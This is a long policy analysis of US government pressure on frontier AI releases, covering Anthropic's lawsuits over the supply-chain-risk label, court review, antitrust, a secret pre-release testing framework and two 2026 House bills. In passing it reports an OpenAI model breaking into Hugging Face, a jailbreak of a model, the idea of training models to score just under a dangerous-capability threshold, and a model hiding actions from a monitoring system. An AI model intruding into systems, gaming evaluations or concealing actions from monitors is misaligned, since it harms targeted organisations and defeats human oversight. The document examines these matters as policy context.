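OpenAI would have had a weak case on these facts. Its best argument would be about authority, because everyone in the industry knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A company that received the same request today would have a better case, because a judge reading the request in context would have to consider Jeffrey Kessler's July warning about developers that bypass the June order's process.

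These cases protect speech, so a company that proved coercion would also have to show that releasing a model counts as speech, which is uncertain. Courts have faced a similar question about computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

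It is harder to argue that the First Amendment protects a frontier model than a program that people can read. Nobody learns much by reading billions of numerical weights, and the developer usually keeps them secret. The model's answers look more like speech, and the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

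Even if courts decide that releasing a model is speech, a request to hold it back because of its hacking ability would probably survive a legal challenge under the reasoning in *Corley*, since officials would be objecting to what the model can do. A request to hold back a model because its output criticised the president would be much easier to challenge. A punishment for public statements by the developer's executives would also be much easier to challenge, because those statements are clearly speech. Anthropic made that argument against the Pentagon.

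### Anthropic's lawsuits over the "supply chain risk" label

The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

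Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applies a law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin decided that this definition refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the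 government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before giving the company notice and a chance to respond.

On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In a memo, the Pentagon said the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under Anthropic's usage restrictions for two years, and in that time had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

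The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that this law's definition also includes anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its operation. The majority read those words as requiring no bad motive. It thought Anthropic met the definition because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, even though it has no switch for turning Claude off inside military systems.

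The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which both men had announced with attacks on the company's politics and attitude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion, and any customer may have good reason to leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But such a reason doesn't explain why the Pentagon complained about the press in its memo, so Lin's account of the motive is more convincing.

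Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress had meant the 2018 law for people who act deceptively. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint. Every developer retrains its models, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably describe any developer as able to manipulate its product. A developer that sells to the military would therefore have to consider the risk of being labeled when it disagrees with the government about other matters, such as a launch date, as well as about weapons and surveillance.

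On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still under way in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Meanwhile, Lin's decision blocks most of the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

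### When a court can review a request

A company without a free-speech claim would normally turn to administrative law. Agencies have only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives them, and even a president needs a legal basis to act. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because he had no legal basis for it. Just Security expects courts to block a mandatory permit for AI models just as quickly if no statute plausibly authorized it.

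A government request is harder to challenge in court than a permit requirement. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to federal agencies, a court usually reviews only "final agency action", meaning that the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. If OpenAI had sued over GPT-5.6, the government could have answered that the company was free to launch at any time. The White House official who denied in July that OpenAI had needed permission was in effect making the same argument. It might also matter that the request came from White House offices, because the Act does not apply to the president and may not apply to some of his close advisers.

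Lin's decision gives companies a partial answer. Hegseth had announced his ban on contractors in a social media post, and the government later conceded that he had no legal power to impose it. Its lawyers then argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. Lin rejected this because an agency could otherwise avoid review by acting without authority. She treated the post as a final action because it came from the head of the department, took effect at once and did not suggest that compliance was optional. The Pentagon could also enforce it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that disobeyed.

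By that reasoning, a cabinet secretary who phones a developer and demands that it withdraw a model within 90 minutes may have taken a reviewable action, but a polite request to consider a slower launch probably isn't one. Lin found that five agencies, including the Commerce Department, had taken only interim steps against Anthropic, and she ruled for them on that claim. Courts can do less the more tentatively officials speak, even if the company understands exactly what they want.

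A formal export-control order is clearly final, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public notice and judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have used the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that the June letter was arbitrary or ignored the evidence, although Lin accepted an argument of that kind about the supply-chain label. It could still have argued that the letter violated the Constitution or that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers.

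Claims that officials exceeded their powers rarely succeed without an ordinary statute to support them. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared one such claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The only claim Anthropic lost outright before Lin was of this type. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June controls, relies partly on the same kind of argument. Its argument that cloud access is not an export is a good one, but a court might well find the question close enough to leave to the department.

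### Why companies seldom sue

A short delay to a model's release would usually end before a judge could rule on it. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days. Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon in 17 days, which is fast for a federal court, and Judge Lin's final judgment took more than five months. Once the model was on sale, the government would ask the court to dismiss the case as moot.

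A company that depends on the government also has a lot to lose. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full ban could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These forecasts came from a party to the case, but the government offered no evidence against them. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic had already suffered the penalty when it sued, but a company that has received only a request still has contracts and working relationships with officials that a lawsuit might end.

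Even Anthropic's supporters often prefer to have others speak for them. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacity. When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market in June, the company itself chose to negotiate, and the models were back on the market within three weeks.

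Fear only partly explains why a company might not challenge government pressure in court. Just Security argues that large firms with good access to the White House may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive regulation. A developer that helps choose the trusted partners for its own model and write the rules for other developers' models has little reason to ask a judge to end the arrangement.

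The remaining potential plaintiffs are customers and excluded rivals. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued because the distributor had too little at stake in a few titles to sue. But after *Murthy*, an outsider must prove that officials caused the loss and that the company would not have done the same anyway. A security firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could have cited OpenAI's public statement that it limited access at the government's request. But if a developer delays a launch without giving a reason, an outsider has almost no evidence to present in court.

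### Antitrust law and coordinated delay

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but companies can behave alike without agreeing with each other. If an official asks three developers to hold back their next models for a month and each decides separately to comply, they have probably not broken antitrust law. But if one developer says it will wait only if the others do, and the official then carries promises between them, a court could find that the developers made an agreement with each other through the official.

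Government encouragement would not excuse AI developers who agreed to pause development together. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that such approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it. Safety would also be a difficult defence. Engineers who refused to compete on price argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the Court held that they could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who jointly paused because they thought racing each other was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

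On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Public support alone is weak evidence, because an executive can say that everyone should slow down without promising that their own company will. The plaintiffs will probably need to show private messages, or delays that made no commercial sense for a company acting alone.

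Eleven days later, all four companies had joined the Joint Commitment. Its controls, audits and board committees carry less legal risk than a shared pause, because they leave each company free to set its own prices and launch dates. A promise that no company would release a model until every company's auditor had finished would be much riskier legally.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The two men may have had different activities in mind. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the same reasoning should apply to most exchanges of test methods or jailbreaks. The agencies have given no such reassurance about agreements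 on how fast to build models.

A waiver from the administration would also protect companies only partially, and full protection would have to come from a statute. The Justice Department can say it does not intend to bring a case, but it cannot stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

One proposed antitrust exemption would follow the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and could extend it to findings about dangerous AI abilities and failed safeguards. If Congress also copied the Act's exclusions, companies still could not legally agree on release dates. That limit seems sensible, because the largest developers would be tempted to use a broader exemption against smaller ones.

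Existing law offers another route through Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The process requires the attorney general's approval, official supervision of meetings, and record-keeping. It is slower than an informal request, which may be why officials have not publicly proposed it for model releases.

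### Rand Paul's speech amendment

*Murthy* made the courts unlikely to help people who object to subtle pressure. Senator Rand Paul wants Congress to ban the contacts themselves, and he made his speech amendment a condition of any long renewal of the 2015 Sharing Act. He has a personal interest, since YouTube removed his video about cloth masks in 2021 and suspended his account for a week. *Dr. Rand Paul Introduces Free Speech Protection Act* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2025) presents the measure as a defence against officials who use secrecy to hide censorship.

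Paul's *Free Speech Protection Act*, the 2023 text of the amendment, is much stricter than the test in *Vullo*. A federal employee could not even "request" or "encourage" an online platform to remove, label or limit protected speech. An employee also could not encourage a platform to hand over information about users, including their IP addresses, without a warrant. Anyone who broke the rule would face discipline that could include dismissal, a penalty of at least $10,000, and the loss of a federal pension and security clearance. People whose speech or data was affected could sue both the agency and the employee.

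A flat ban has an advantage over the courts' approach because the request itself would be illegal, so nobody would have to work out whether a phone call contained a hidden threat. Agencies would also have to report their communications with platforms every 90 days, and the White House budget office would publish the reports. Most chatbot services would probably count as platforms, because the text borrows a broad definition from a 1996 internet law.

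But the ban would miss most of the pressure on AI developers described so far. Asking a company to delay a model because of its hacking ability is not asking it to censor speech, unless courts decide that releasing a model is speech. The same is true of pressure over who becomes a trusted partner or what a military contract allows. The reports would help more, because under the 2023 text the public would have learned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Altman spoke in June. The report would not have had to describe what they said, however, unless the conversation broke the rule.

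Critics of the amendment have good reason to fear that it would discourage useful contact. If hackers were using a developer's model to break into hospitals, a CISA employee would need a warrant before encouraging the developer to share the hackers' IP addresses. IP addresses are the clearest example of the information the 2015 Sharing Act was written to get companies to share. The reporting rule makes exceptions for child exploitation, human trafficking and drugs, but not for hacking. The 2023 text would also require agencies to release records of their communications with platforms on request, with no exemption for trade secrets or classified information. Anyone who asked could therefore obtain a company's report of an unpatched flaw.

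Paul could fix much of this with an exception for cyber threat indicators and unpatched flaws. The penalties would still make officials cautious, because someone who could lose a pension over a badly worded email will often decide not to send it. A court would also presume an official liable once the plaintiff showed that the official had contacted a platform about the plaintiff's posts or data. Paul intends the bill to make officials cautious, but if CISA hesitates for a week before telling a small hospital that hackers are in its network, the delay could do serious harm.

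## Proposals for publication, records and expiry dates

Rand Paul's bill would publish a log of officials' contacts with online platforms, but it also includes a ban that could stop useful warnings. Other critics would let officials keep talking to AI developers without such a ban, as long as the officials publish their procedures, record their requests, and justify the arrangement again after a set time. Most of this argument is about the testing framework, because so few people can read it.

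### Who may read the testing framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials showed the final text to a larger group of companies, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that a month later the companies were essentially relying on memory. Two developers could therefore follow different versions of the same rule in good faith, and neither could prove which version was correct.

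Companies that missed the briefing know even less. Semafor reported concern in the industry that these firms may not submit their models, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. If so, the secrecy works against the government's aim of testing powerful models.

In August the White House gave little explanation for not publishing the framework. One official told Axios that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, though *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) points out that the order doesn't require publication either. Yet officials had told companies to expect a public event promoting the framework later that month. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that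 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling".

In an August letter, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked the administration nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) gives the full letter. In the seventh question, the most relevant to informal governance, the senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to change a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls, and how officials record such demands. The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Democrats were still pressing for answers two months later, as Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret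 AI framework*.

In October, Conner was still asking basic questions in Lawfare, such as who has a copy. In Tech Policy Press, Michelle De Mooy proposes testing any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
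- What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy also suggests that each review end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could go ahead. This last rule is probably the most valuable, because without it officials could hold up a model by not replying.

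### The lawsuit over the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. These exemptions generally allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. The Act also directs agencies to publish their substantive and procedural rules even if no one requests them. The administration would presumably answer that this requirement doesn't cover a voluntary framework because it isn't a rule.

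Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the procedure, the terms for taking part, the participants and the process for granting access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. In September the government produced the 132 pages of mostly blacked-out records, and the two sides agreed on a narrower request.

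On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records that matched the narrower request, despite what The Information describes as an agreement struck in September. But the government also had to supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

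- a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which is the only record the government cites on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle;
- 28 messages to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The third item bears on who picks the partners. In June OpenAI announced only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Messages from officials telling labs which partners are "cleared" sound much more like approval. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited preview began and five weeks before the framework existed. The index doesn't name the labs, and one of the 28 is a letter from the Commerce Department that may concern Anthropic, so this isn't proof about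 OpenAI, but it is the best public evidence that officials were approving names.

The government gave four grounds for its refusal, and they are not equally convincing.

The national security exemption, Exemption 1, covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, which the rules allow in some circumstances even after a records request. They would still have to explain why they cannot release any part of the document, since it presumably repeats the 30-day limit already public in the published order.

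Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and the government cites the 2015 Sharing Act as that statute. The Act shields cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with officials. A procedure that officials wrote themselves is hard to describe as either. If a court accepted the government's argument, a law meant to reassure companies that report attacks would also let the government hide its own rules.

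Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects confidential commercial information. The government argues that the partner names come from confidential customer lists, which is plausible, although Anthropic itself named the launch partners for Project Glasswing.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well but the framework much less well, because officials had finished the framework and shown it to outside companies. Courts have also long been hostile to "secret law", meaning rules that an agency has adopted and applies but won't publish.

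The government will probably be able to keep the draft order and many of the names secret. Its case for withholding all seven pages of the framework looks weak, though judges tend to defer to officials on national security. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November. Delay helps the government in any case. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that each new model is subject to rules that nobody can examine in time to make a difference, and that California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

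### Records of calls and meetings

A records request helps only if a record exists. Regulations under the Federal Records Act require agencies to document substantive decisions and commitments that officials reach orally, including by telephone. Agencies should therefore have notes of the calls in which officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and of Howard Lutnick's conversation with Sam Altman if it produced a commitment. Outsiders can rarely enforce this existing duty in court, so a proposal to log every request to a developer would mostly strengthen it by setting a deadline and giving someone the records to read.

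Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group that an agency sets up to get collective advice normally needs a charter and a balanced membership if it includes outsiders. The group must announce its meetings, open them to the public unless an exception applies, and keep minutes. It ends after two years unless the government renews it. In 2020 a federal judge held that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, had to follow the Act.

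The Act probably doesn't cover the August meeting, because a briefing is not advice and companies that comment separately on a draft are advising as individuals. Officials would have more trouble defending a standing group of developers that met regularly to agree on recommendations. The Act also excludes committees made up entirely of federal officials, so it is unlikely to apply to Trump's AI task force.

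For almost twenty years, operators of critical infrastructure had a middle option between open meetings and informal ones. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), using a power in its founding law to exempt such bodies from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Power companies, banks and hospitals could discuss weaknesses with officials in private. But the department had to publish the council's purpose and membership, and the council would expire after two years unless the department extended it in writing.

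The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, along with other advisory bodies. Industry groups objected that companies would speak less freely without it, and officials were reportedly working on a replacement in early 2026. AI developers could use something similar. CIPAC kept its discussions secret but made its list of participants public. For the testing framework, the White House has published neither the discussions nor a list of participants.

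### What could be public, and when

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking benchmark would show attackers which techniques worry the NSA most, and perhaps which systems it thinks are exposed. Developers could train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its dangerous ability. Even honest developers might spoil a public test by accidentally training on the answers. Thieves could use a current list of trusted partners to find a powerful hacking model. And companies may reveal less to testers if they expect rivals to read the results.

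These arguments support keeping the test and some of the names secret, but they do little to justify hiding the procedure, especially since officials have already shown it to the developers most able to exploit it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that secrecy also carries a risk, because a classified benchmark and threshold may let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

The table below is one way of dividing the material.

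| Item | Who could see it, and when | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, including appeals | Public at once | Tells companies what to do and gives attackers almost nothing |
| Time limits | Public at once | The order already gives the main one; the missing parts are when it starts and what happens when it ends |
| Developers taking part | Public at once | NIST already names the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI |
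| Trusted partners | Criteria public at once; names to Congress at once and to the public after general release | A current list could guide thieves, but a permanently secret one could hide favouritism |
| Number of reviews | Public later, as yearly totals | A running count could reveal an unannounced launch |
| Outcomes | Restrictions public at once, with a reason; other results after release | Customers need to know why a product has disappeared |
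| Test content | General description to Congress; live test questions never | Publication would ruin the test |
| Flaws found | Public after repair; before that, only those who can fix them | Follows the usual custom for software flaws |

De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long reviews took and how they ended. These figures need some care because so few developers are likely to be covered. If officials reported one restriction in a year when only three companies submitted models, rivals could probably guess which company it applied to. That loss of confidentiality seems acceptable, since customers usually notice a restriction anyway.

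Foreign investment reviews show that confidentiality and public reporting can work together. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines whether foreign purchases of American companies threaten national security, a subject at least as commercially sensitive as an AI launch. The law keeps companies' filings confidential but sets public deadlines, normally 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation. Each year the committee publishes figures on the cases it handled and how they ended.

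Test content is the hardest item to publish. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are good, and partial publication wouldn't solve that. Outsiders can fail to notice for years that a secret test is badly designed. Congress has few staff who could evaluate one, so independent experts with security clearances would be a better check. The senators' letter asked whether such experts could take part. Retired test questions could eventually be published.

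Developers have shown they can publish a lot about a dangerous event fairly quickly. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and outside evaluators published an analysis the same day. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the framework, arguing that those evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the same behaviour.

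### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

In return for the antitrust defence it gives companies, section 708 of the Defense Production Act imposes a good deal of procedure on voluntary agreements for national defence:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom the president delegates the power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
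2. An official with delegated power must get the attorney general's approval before consulting industry. The attorney general first consults the chair of the FTC.
3. Officials announce the meetings that develop the agreement at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs them, the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and someone makes a full transcript.
4. The responsible official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends Congress a copy. The attorney general publishes a finding that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
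5. Participants keep records of what they do under the agreement, which the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless officials make and publish the same findings again.

The public can read the agreement and the transcripts, except for classified or otherwise protected parts. Most of the Defense Production Act's main powers expire on a set date unless Congress renews them, but the expiry clause exempts section 708, which stays available even if those powers lapse.

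Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 has hardly any of this. The order describes a general security need but doesn't require anyone to find that a particular arrangement is necessary. It gives the attorney general and the FTC no role in supervising the testing framework. It also doesn't require transcripts, publication of the final text, or an end date.

The administration did not break any rule by leaving these safeguards out. Section 708 is for competitors whose cooperation might otherwise violate antitrust law, and a developer that shows its own model to the government is not making a deal with its rivals. Section 708 would fit better if several developers wanted to agree on common release conditions or a joint response to a dangerous flaw. But the reasons for the safeguards apply in both situations, because a few large companies and officials privately make decisions that affect everyone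 else in the market.

The obvious objection is that these steps take time. The public meeting on the pandemic agreement for medical suppliers was in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. Three months is far too long for a decision about one model, but it is tolerable for writing the standing procedure, which took the administration two months in 2026 without any of these steps.

### Fixed expiry or scheduled review

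Few people have proposed an expiry date for the testing framework itself. De Mooy comes closest, proposing expiry as a penalty for failing to report rather than on a set date. If the reviewing authority failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If the failures persisted, the framework would lapse or need new approval from lawmakers.

Some proposals for AI legislation include time limits. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from the same year, would let AI companies apply for two-year, renewable exemptions from federal rules. California's frontier AI law has no expiry date, but from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions.

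The 2015 Sharing Act is a discouraging example of fixed expiry, since its deadline put pressure on the companies it protected and produced little review. Fixed expiry worked better in surveillance law. The power that the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk expired in June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk programme. In this case, the government stood to lose from the deadline. The public also knew from Edward Snowden's leaks what the power was for, and Congress might well have renewed it unchanged without the leaks.

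An expiry date for the testing framework should apply to what the government gains, such as early access and a say over partners. The duties to keep a developer's secrets and limit their use should continue for any information already shared. The framework would have to be published first, because Congress can't sensibly decide whether to renew it without reading it.

Expiry dates work less well for informal arrangements, because officials don't need a framework to telephone a developer. If the framework lapsed and nothing replaced it, officials could go back to improvising as they did in June, and companies would lose whatever protection the text gives them. A fixed end date makes more sense for measures with legal force, such as Lutnick's open-ended right to reimpose export controls on Anthropic's models.

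Scheduled review avoids a sudden gap, but officials can easily ignore it. An agency that reviews its own programme will usually find that it is working, and a late report often has no consequences. The AI task force could review the framework as part of the work it has to finish in February 2027, but nothing publicly known requires it to do so or to publish its findings.

Under Section 708, an agreement expires by default, but the executive branch can renew it by publishing its reasons, so a single senator cannot block renewal. The drawback is that officials judge their own work. Since 1997, the Maritime Administration has repeatedly renewed one such agreement, under which shipping companies promise vessels to the military in an emergency. These renewals may look automatic, but the agreement's terms are public, unlike those of the testing framework.

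Five years would be much too long for AI. The government's approach changed several times in just the eight months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the December deadlines for outside auditors. A one-year term, renewable only if officials publish the procedure and the yearly figures, would suit the framework better. A hold on a particular model should last weeks at most, and the model should be released by default when the hold expires.

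## Proposals for a law, and the case for staying voluntary

Publishing the testing framework, or giving it an end date, would leave officials with the same powers they had in June. They could still ask a developer to hold back a model and use export controls if it refused. Some critics therefore want Congress to specify when the government may hold back a model. Others want the government to do less, and fear that a statute would make a temporary practice permanent.

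Both remedies probably need legislation. The administration relied on existing laws in June, so a promise to stay out of release decisions would last only as long as officials chose to keep it. The main disagreement is over what a new law should contain and how much it should require of developers.

### Two bills from July 2026

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give officials explicit power to stop an AI model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The legislation tracker LegiScan (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the bill. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. They introduced it in the week the public learned that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, according to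 The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

The FRONTIER Act would not make developers wait for approval. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the company's size. Every covered company publishes a report on a new model by launch day. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publishes a safety framework and hires an auditor each year. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also keep an outside verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, that reports on its safeguards at least every six months. The closest thing to a developer licence is a registration that large developers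 must file and pay for, but no official has to approve it.

The table compares the emergency powers in the two bills.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA's director |
| Standard | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A "covered incident" has already happened |
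| Warning first | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | Not required |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| First appeal | Hearing at Commerce, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours and an answer within five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, but only after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
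| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day |
| Other federal powers | Barred if officials act on the same ground | Unaffected |

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Howard Lutnick could have issued a provisional order that evening, but only after explaining in writing why he had no time to warn Anthropic first. He would have had to describe the danger, which his actual letter did not do, and state the conditions for lifting the order. At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen the information he relied on, and he would have had the burden of justifying the order.

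Anthropic could not have gone to an ordinary court, however. Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the order lapse after 45 days, that review never happens. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13, so officials could have imposed either under this bill without defending it before a judge. That seems a serious flaw, though the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

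It is also doubtful that the problem with Fable met the bill's standard. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed a few minor, known flaws, which are far less serious than 50 deaths. But one of the company's best arguments, that eight other models could do the same thing, would have been harder to use under the bill. The bill excludes information the public can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", so pointing to other AI models would not meet that exclusion.

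### A clause that targets informal restrictions

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act limits informal governance by making the emergency order the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to suspend, restrict or put conditions on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It applies to any action with that "purpose or effect". Anything done outside the procedure is unenforceable, and the developer can sue.

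The clause applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who instead cites foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, or an ordinary hacking risk could argue that it does not apply. A judge might examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but the developer would first have to sue. Congress could extend the clause to every restriction based on what a model can do, though that might also block defensible controls, such as a ban on sending a model's weights to a hostile army.

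The other gap is that making a request "unenforceable" has little effect when the developer complies without being forced. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The clause would have given OpenAI a stronger bargaining position, since both sides would have known that Lutnick could not lawfully use another power to get the same result on the same ground. It would not have helped a security firm that wanted the model, because only the developer can sue.

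The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add a formal power while leaving the informal ones in place. It requires a company to be able to stop a model, cut off users or suspend accounts. After a covered incident, the Homeland Security Secretary may order the company to act in proportion to the danger. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills ten people or causes $100 million in losses, but also a model concealing an action from a monitoring system, which may cause no harm.

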